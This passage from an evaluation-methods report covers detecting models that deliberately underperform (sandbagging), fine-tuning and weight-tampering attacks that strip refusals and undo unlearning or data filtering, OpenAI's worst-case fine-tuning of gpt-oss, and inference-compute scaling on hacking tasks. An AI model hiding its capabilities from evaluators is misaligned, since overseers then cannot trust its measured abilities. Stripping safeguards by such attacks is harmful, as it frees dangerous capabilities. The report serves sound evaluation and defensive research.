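P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Take a model with θ = 1 and two questions with a = 1.5. It has a 95% chance of passing an easy question with b = −1 and a 5% chance of passing a hard one with b = 3. The chance that it fails the easy one and passes the hard one is only about 0.2%. A person-fit statistic combines such probabilities over the whole test to measure how unusual the pattern of answers is.

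Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on 196 harmful requests, counting each refusal as a correct answer. They prompted models to be more cautious than usual during the evaluation, and set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 90% of cases in which the model was extra cautious only about its weakest subject, and 97% of cases in which a phrase triggered the caution. It flagged only 35% of cases in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because the answers then looked like those of an ordinary model with a higher θ.

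Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of these uniform changes by comparing each model's ability on a 40-question test with an estimate from before the intervention. The two tests together caught 94–97% of cases of every kind, though they would also flag at least 10% of ordinary models. These experiments used only prompted models and measured willingness to refuse. The same statistics might reveal a model that deliberately fails some chemistry questions, but nobody has shown this with a trained model hiding a capability.

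Evaluators can apply the same idea to whole tests. Suppose that models with a certain programming score usually get about 60% on a set of hacking exercises, with a standard deviation of eight points. A model with that programming score that gets 20% on hacking is five standard deviations below the prediction. Something specific to hacking is probably lowering its score, but that could be data filtering, in which case the model lacks the skill rather than hiding it. Honest models can also have unusual patterns of scores. In the auditing game, the small comparison model scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, higher than some much larger models, so an evaluator who expected larger models to do better would have wrongly suspected those models of holding back.

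### When the developer says that the model is restricted

If a developer openly says that its system refuses hacking requests, the evaluator already knows that the system is holding back and needs to find out by how much. Training on correct examples is still the most useful of these methods for anyone with suitable access. It also improved honest models, which confused the blue team, but in this case those gains are not false alarms, because someone who stole the weights could obtain them too. For a similar reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize recovery, which removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance.

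The evaluator still has to exclude gains from a quirk of the test, as in tic-tac-toe. To measure how much the restriction itself suppresses, the evaluator can give a comparable unrestricted model the same training and subtract its gain from the restricted model's. Training is harder to use on open-ended work such as research, where correct demonstrations may not exist. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model could disrupt the reasoning style of a model trained to think at length.

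An evaluator who has the model's weights but no correct examples can fall back on adding noise to the weights. If a noisy version does well, and still does well on new questions, the original model had at least that much skill. The new questions are needed because the evaluator picked that version as the best of many, so its first score may have been luck. Adding noise to the weights does not affect a safeguard classifier outside the model.

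An outsider with only a chat window can compare the restricted system's scores with those of similar models. If similar models score about 60% on the hacking exercises and the restricted system scores 10%, the restriction is hiding perhaps 50 points of ability, unless the developer kept hacking material out of the training data. A score from before the developer added the restriction would be better evidence. Checking for scores below chance is less likely to help, because an openly restricted model usually refuses instead of choosing wrong answers. A probe can suggest that a model is holding back, but it doesn't show what the model would otherwise score.

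Detection becomes useful again once the evaluator has removed the declared restriction, because the model may have others. If its hacking score is still far below what its other scores predict, the evaluator should train it on hacking exercises specifically. Training Oak only on other subjects would not have revealed its hidden skill.

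## Fine-tuning against refusals, unlearning and filtered training data

Most of the artificial locks described above opened after one to a few hundred training examples. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering vary more, because they leave different amounts of the capability in the weights. Someone with the weights can attack all three by training the model further, so they can be compared by how much training each one withstands and what material the attacker needs.

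The comparison matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, and the developer then can't see what users do with the model or take it back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that testing a model under hostile fine-tuning should be a necessary step before release. Developers have not always done this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's reports on its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models mention no such tests.

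### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Safety reports on other open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of what it could do after someone had modified it.

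The researchers first specified an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialised training material and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To play this role, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods and ran the model at its highest effort setting. Few real attackers could match that, so the study comes close to the "bounding adversaries" that Redwood Research describes.

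The researchers easily removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests held up. Much less training can also remove refusals. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on only ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to use a web browser, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. They added specialist training material, some of it aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Assembling some of this material probably took more expertise than a novice has, so the fine-tuned model should be better than any model a novice could produce alone.

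OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of its strongest models. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3. It scored lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3–5 points better than an open model with a browser from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

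The fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open models, but mostly by small margins. It had a clear lead only on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, where the original gpt-oss was already ahead. It beat the approximate human expert score of 20% on a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats. On a test of finding errors in protocols, it scored below the 54% that an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

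### A score of zero and a halved dataset

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the test with long written answers because it refused to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts. The zero doesn't measure what the model knows, because any model that refused every question would score zero, however much it knew.

The other models in the comparison also refused, so the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from them. gpt-oss rarely refused on the remaining biology tests, which mostly ask harmless questions about the same skills, so its scores there were informative even before the fine-tuning.

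OpenAI had also restricted what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities that had trained on the full biology datasets. Once they had removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology.

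Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little. A likely reason is that a fact that appears in 1,000 documents will still appear in about 500 after the cut, which may be enough for the model to learn it. The researchers suggest that the result could also be mildly reassuring, since an attacker who gave the model more biology text might not gain much either. But some other difference in how gpt-oss and o4-mini were trained could have hidden an effect.

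### Why training for hacking added so little

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level exercises and five simulated computer networks for the final test. They also blocked the model from web pages containing solutions.

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

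Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and from browsing, and neither helped with the hacking exercises. The original gpt-oss never refused them. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed in ways that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on similar long tasks, which left less for further training to improve.

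The researchers also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. Letting the model retry would add more, but they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

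### What the study established

Under its safety framework, OpenAI classifies a biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even after the fine-tuning. The result contributed to the decision to release the model.

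Wallace and colleagues admit they may have missed some of what the model could do. Their training material was fairly small and had gaps, such as the lack of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers have got better results by letting a model delegate work to helpers. They also did no further pre-training, so they don't know what an attacker would gain by restoring the documents OpenAI filtered out.

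The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. This makes those models look weaker than they are, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download, though gpt-oss is no less dangerous in absolute terms. The researchers warn that a series of open releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each adds very little.

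The comparison with o3 was reassuring because o3 was a leading model and was below the High level. OpenAI's leading models are no longer below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. An open model could now be far less capable than the leading closed models and still be above the High threshold.

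Open models have also improved. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The strongest comparison models succeeded in an average of 20.

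The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so Kimi K3 probably scored lower because it was less skilled, rather than because it refused. Its scores are still lower bounds on what someone could train it to do. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that lag holds, an assurance that open models are weaker than today's best closed model will be out of date within a year.

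### Tampering as a substitute for unknown prompts

Fine-tuning attacks can also help evaluators of closed models, whose users can change only the prompt. Che and colleagues note that nobody can try every prompt, because there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (word fragments) than particles in the known universe. Somebody may therefore later find a better prompt than the evaluator did.

One approach borrows from safety engineering, where engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load because they can't foresee every stress. Similarly, an evaluator can tamper with a model's weights or internal activity, which ordinary users can't do. If tampering usually gets more out of a model than any prompt does, the score after tampering is a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve.

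To test this, Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or altering its internal activity.

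In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt. To test whether this would hold for an unseen prompt attack, team members linked to the AI Security Institute ran one that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 models.

These results support the argument, but tampering doesn't give an upper bound, since a secret attack did better in five cases. Che and colleagues also tried their attacks on the original Llama model, before unlearning. The best prompt raised its score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. Tampering seems most useful when there is suppression to undo. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should try both prompting and tampering and keep the higher score.

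Tampering can also help to predict which models are vulnerable to prompts. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.83 if the four included tampering and 0.77 if they didn't. They repeated the experiments on nine fine-tuned versions of Llama, eight of them tuned to refuse harmful requests. Tampering worked against all the refusal methods, and fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompt attacks.

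### How quickly fine-tuning undid unlearning

The eight unlearning methods include gradient difference, which trains the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject while preserving its performance on other text. RMU pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction when the subject comes up. Representation rerouting is the circuit-breaking technique described earlier. Tamper attack resistance simulates later fine-tuning during training to prepare the model for it. The table gives each method's scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%.

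| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
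| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tampering raised the score of the model with representation rerouting to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. No prompt raised it above 28%, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have thought that the rerouting had worked almost perfectly.

None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. With so few examples, the training must mainly have revealed knowledge that was still in the weights.

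Tamper attack resistance held up much better, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the method left the model barely able to write, and so of little use to attackers or anyone else. The model scored 0.12 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 0.78 for the original. Gradient difference did similar damage and still failed to resist tampering.

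Che and colleagues studied only one fairly small model, and other researchers have used different models and attacks, so published defences are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of attacks and defences to make comparison easier. It measures both how readily a model gives harmful answers after an attack and how much general skill it retains. Evaluators need both measurements because an attack that removes a model's refusals but ruins its reasoning would make the model look less capable than it is.

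### Models that never saw the material

*Deep Ignorance* tested data filtering by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

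The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They scored close to chance on biology questions when they couldn't exploit clues in the answer options. The researchers then fine-tuned them on scientific text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

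The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. This did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly made circuit-breaking ineffective. A company that customised a circuit-broken model for an ordinary purpose could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes little compute in absolute terms. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One high-end chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about nine hours. *Deep Ignorance* argues more generally that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

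They think good training material would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to create, and that dataset is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. They don't know how well an attacker could do with a cheaper or less accurate dataset.

The models were also weak by current standards. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it scored 50% on a public four-option test of hazardous biology. Guessing would score about 25%, so filtering could lower the score by at most about 25 points. A stronger model, with more general science to build on, might learn the missing subject from less text.

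### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train a filtered model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The models did well when they had the abstract.

Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when it was given the answer. But no defence held when the model was both fine-tuned and given abstracts. So an evaluator cannot use a test of what a filtered model remembers to put an upper limit on what it could do with a search engine.

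In 2025 the team did not consider this a serious weakness, because a person who could find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. The paper's lead author has since changed position. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) calls that argument a product of the chatbot era and draws a comparison with programming, where O'Brien knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models and worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" of it.

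Filtering at the scale of a leading model may also remove much less skill. Moonshot left hacking material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. An attacker who restored all of the difference by fine-tuning would gain only 9.5 points.

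### Attempts to make removal last

In 2026, some researchers tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, but a filter can also remove individual words and passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares both approaches with RMU on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the largest models, compared with undoing RMU, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much training text and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. As models grew, restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of pre-training compute for all three methods, and RMU weakened fastest.

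In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), models pre-train on filtered text, but once every 50 steps they take a step in the opposite direction from normal training on some of the removed medical documents, which makes them worse at predicting medical text. When this technique is used to make a finished model unlearn something, it tends to damage the model's other abilities, but spreading it across pre-training did much less damage.

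They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and measured how much text it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
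| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made document filtering three times as hard to undo in the smallest model and 20 times as hard in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings in the largest model, with gentler suppression and stronger token filtering. In that model, suppression barely changed general performance but made it somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

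The first column seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which fine-tuning on 300 million tokens failed to undo document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi undid it with 100,000. The main reason is probably that the two studies used different tests of whether the filtering had been undone. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas answering questions about biological threats requires particular facts. The unfiltered model in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison also had no extra training on medical papers, so it was fairly easy to match. The subjects, filters and model sizes differed too. An evaluator who reports how much fine-tuning it took to undo a filter should therefore also report what the model could do afterwards.

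Even the best result in the table requires little computation. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens of pre-training text per parameter, so 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training text. That is roughly the length of 15 or 20 books. Anyone can download that much text on medicine, but needing 20 times as much material could be an obstacle for a subject on which little has been published. Nobody knows yet whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

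### The cost of undoing each restriction

All these studies measure how hard it is to restore a capability to the restricted model, but an attacker may also be able to use that model to improve a different one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning another model on a restricted model's harmless answers can make the other model more capable of harmful tasks.

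The table below leaves that route aside and assumes an attacker who has the restricted model's weights.

| Restriction | Cost to undo | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Ten examples for GPT-3.5; one extra stage of reinforcement learning for gpt-oss | The restriction lowers the estimate by almost nothing. A helpful-only model's score, with tools and further training, is a lower bound. |
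| Unlearning | At most 16 steps and 128 examples for most methods that Che and colleagues tested, and sometimes one step | Assume that the attacker can get close to the original model's score. Failed prompts are weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. |
| Halving the data on a subject | Possibly nothing, since gpt-oss did about as well as a model trained on the full data | Treat the model as unrestricted unless a comparison shows otherwise. |
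| Filtering out whole documents | More than 300 million tokens to restore answers in *Deep Ignorance*; 0.1 million to restore text prediction in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model; almost nothing if the attacker can put the facts in the prompt | The score after fine-tuning limits only attackers with no better training material or methods than the evaluators. Evaluators also need a score with the facts supplied. |
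| Filtering with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million tokens to restore text prediction in a model with about a billion parameters | The same as for filtering, but the attacker needs more text. There is no basis yet for applying the 20-fold increase to a leading model. |

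## Gains from more computing time, more attempts and better tools

Some systems do less because they run at low effort, on a small budget or without tools. Their weights are intact, so anyone who can change these settings gets the rest of the capability straight away, without the jailbreak or further training needed to undo refusals or data filtering. An evaluator with the same access can turn the settings up and measure the result, but still has to estimate how far someone with more money or better software would get.

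### Effort settings and token budgets

Developers usually charge for each token (word fragment) that a model reads or writes, so evaluators often use the number of tokens to measure inference compute. Token counts work well for comparing budgets on one model but less well across models, because a larger model uses more computing for each token.

An effort setting controls roughly how many tokens a model uses on a request. It affects the model's reasoning, written answer and tool use, according to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation. Most Claude models default to "high", the third of five levels, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to "medium". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also lists "medium" as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, which has three higher levels. An outsider who tests one of these products without changing the setting may therefore not see its best performance.

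A Claude model set to low effort still reasons about a hard enough problem, though less than it would at a higher level, so the setting is not a strict limit. Different models can also reason different amounts at the same effort level, so an evaluator who found that "high" was enough for one model has to check again for the next.

Raising the effort setting sometimes changes very little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, using about 42,000 tokens per attempt. It scored 99.8% at each of the next three levels, using up to about 100,000. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells customers that "high" already gives most of the gain, and advises them to keep "max" for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where cost doesn't matter.

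A token budget ends the run when the tokens run out, whether or not the model has finished. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, very long runs also need compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model. With compaction, a single run can use tens of millions of tokens. A developer's cap on session length is probably a weak restriction, because a user can similarly ask for a summary and paste it into a new session.

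### Plotting score against compute

In a compute-scaling probe, the evaluator tests a system at several token budgets and plots the score against the logarithm of the budget, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. The evaluator then checks whether the curve has flattened. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the system can do, according to *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) by the British AI Security Institute (AISI).

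The evaluator doesn't need a separate run for each budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its best score on a task, which shows how it would have scored if the run had stopped earlier. They then estimated how fast the curve was still rising at the end:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

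If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that slope held, the model would score 53% with 500 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one point as a plateau.

Evaluators often see scores rise in a straight line as the budget grows, but that trend might not hold. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains these straight lines by looking at single tasks. On one task, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until the budget reaches a certain size and then rising fairly quickly. When the tasks in a test need many different budgets, the sum of their curves can look like a straight line.

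The line therefore depends partly on which tasks the test includes. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or somewhat more slowly. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. If a test has nothing longer than a day's work, scores will stop rising once the model can do a day's work, even if a larger budget would let it do longer tasks. A plateau at 95% may only show that the test has run out of hard tasks, but if scores level off at 40%, that suggests something other than the budget is limiting the system.

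Evaluators have reason to extrapolate from smaller token budgets because large ones are expensive. Jorgensen and colleagues studied one evaluation that involved five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or nearly 27 billion in all. They found that 20 runs stopped at one million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solved tasks that older ones never had, and data from the older models was of little use in predicting which tasks those would be.

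Stopping long runs early can also distort the curve. In a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that cutting an agent off early probably greatly understates the best performance it could reach with that budget. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might skip some early exploration and go straight for an answer. Using scores from runs that were cut off would therefore make performance at small budgets look too low, the curve too steep and the extrapolation too high.

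### Repeated attempts

A user can also spend more by making several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that looks nearly useless on a single attempt may be quite dependable for someone who can make 100. If it completes a task 2% of the time, the probability that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic.

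Evaluators call this quantity pass@k. They rarely know p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

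That is higher than the 41% that p = 10% would give, but the estimator is correct on average. The number of successes varies from one set of ten attempts to the next. If p really is 10%, the estimator averages 41% over many sets, while putting each set's success rate into the first formula gives an average of only about 35%.

Both formulas apply to one task at a time. Applying the first to the average score on a whole test can give a very inaccurate estimate, as three invented tests show. On each test, a system succeeds in 2% of its attempts overall.

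| How the successes are spread | Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% success rate | 87% |
| Half the tasks have a 4% success rate and the rest have none | 49% |
| The system always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others | 2% |

Real test results can be close to the bottom row. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed 61.7% of attempts on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks. If every task had that success rate, Mythos 5 would solve about 94% of them at least once in three attempts, but it solved only 66.7%. It solved 58.3% on all three attempts, compared with the 23% expected under the same assumption. For most tasks, it either succeeded every time or failed every time, so trying again seldom helped. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found a similar pattern on a public test of command-line work, where the results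 of repeated attempts at the same task were highly correlated.

The other problem is that a user has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when the goal is to break into a computer, because the attack either works or doesn't. If the task is to write a laboratory protocol, 100 attempts may produce two good protocols and 98 flawed ones, and someone who can't tell them apart has gained very little. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is one way to choose without checking the answers. But if the correct answer appears only 2% of the time, a wrong answer may easily be more common. When Wallace and colleagues tried majority voting with gpt-oss, it gained nothing.

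For tasks whose results are easy to check, cost is a better guide than the number of attempts. The security company Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a task with a 2% success rate would cost about $500 per success, which many criminals could afford.

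The cost per success also helps evaluators choose a token budget. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. A larger budget may solve more tasks than the one with the lowest cost per success, so an evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker should keep testing beyond that point.

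### Measurements at rising budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular began reporting large gains on hacking tasks from larger token budgets. Earlier models had usually lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget helped little. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI gave them up to 50 million tokens per task and found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

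McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, later combined hacking results of this kind with tests in other subjects. On 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit. The scores at 50 million tokens are therefore only a lower bound on what the models can do, and AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million.

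AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The network has no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to it. No model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so none would have finished in a test with the common limit of a few million.

According to AISI, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with up to 100 million tokens finished the first simulated network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same network in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

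McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models had reached a plateau on The Last Ones. The newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is stuck or has nearly finished the task.

AISI also converts its results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about two hours to 14 hours.

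The 14-hour figure is shaky because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Two months earlier, AISI had said that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. It kept the cap to compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understated what they could do. The single model's increase from 40 minutes to four hours is more convincing because it lies within the range of the tasks.

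Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget above the largest that published tests usually allow. The fifth column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tried | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the end |
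|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | One or two of six |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
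| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

For each tenfold increase in computing budget, TerminalBench scores rose about as much as FrontierMath scores. The total gain on TerminalBench looks very small only because the budget barely grew. HealthBench scores did plateau, rising by only 0.3 points when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

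These scores may overstate what some users could achieve. A model could submit up to 999 answers per task and got credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, it was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and nine without it. An attacker whose software can check the answers could provide this feedback, but someone asking questions that only an expert could check could not, and may gain even less than the model did without feedback.

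When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small trial, using another language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some tests.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. An evaluator who tries only one way of using the budget may therefore underestimate the system, and the better way can change from one generation of models to the next.

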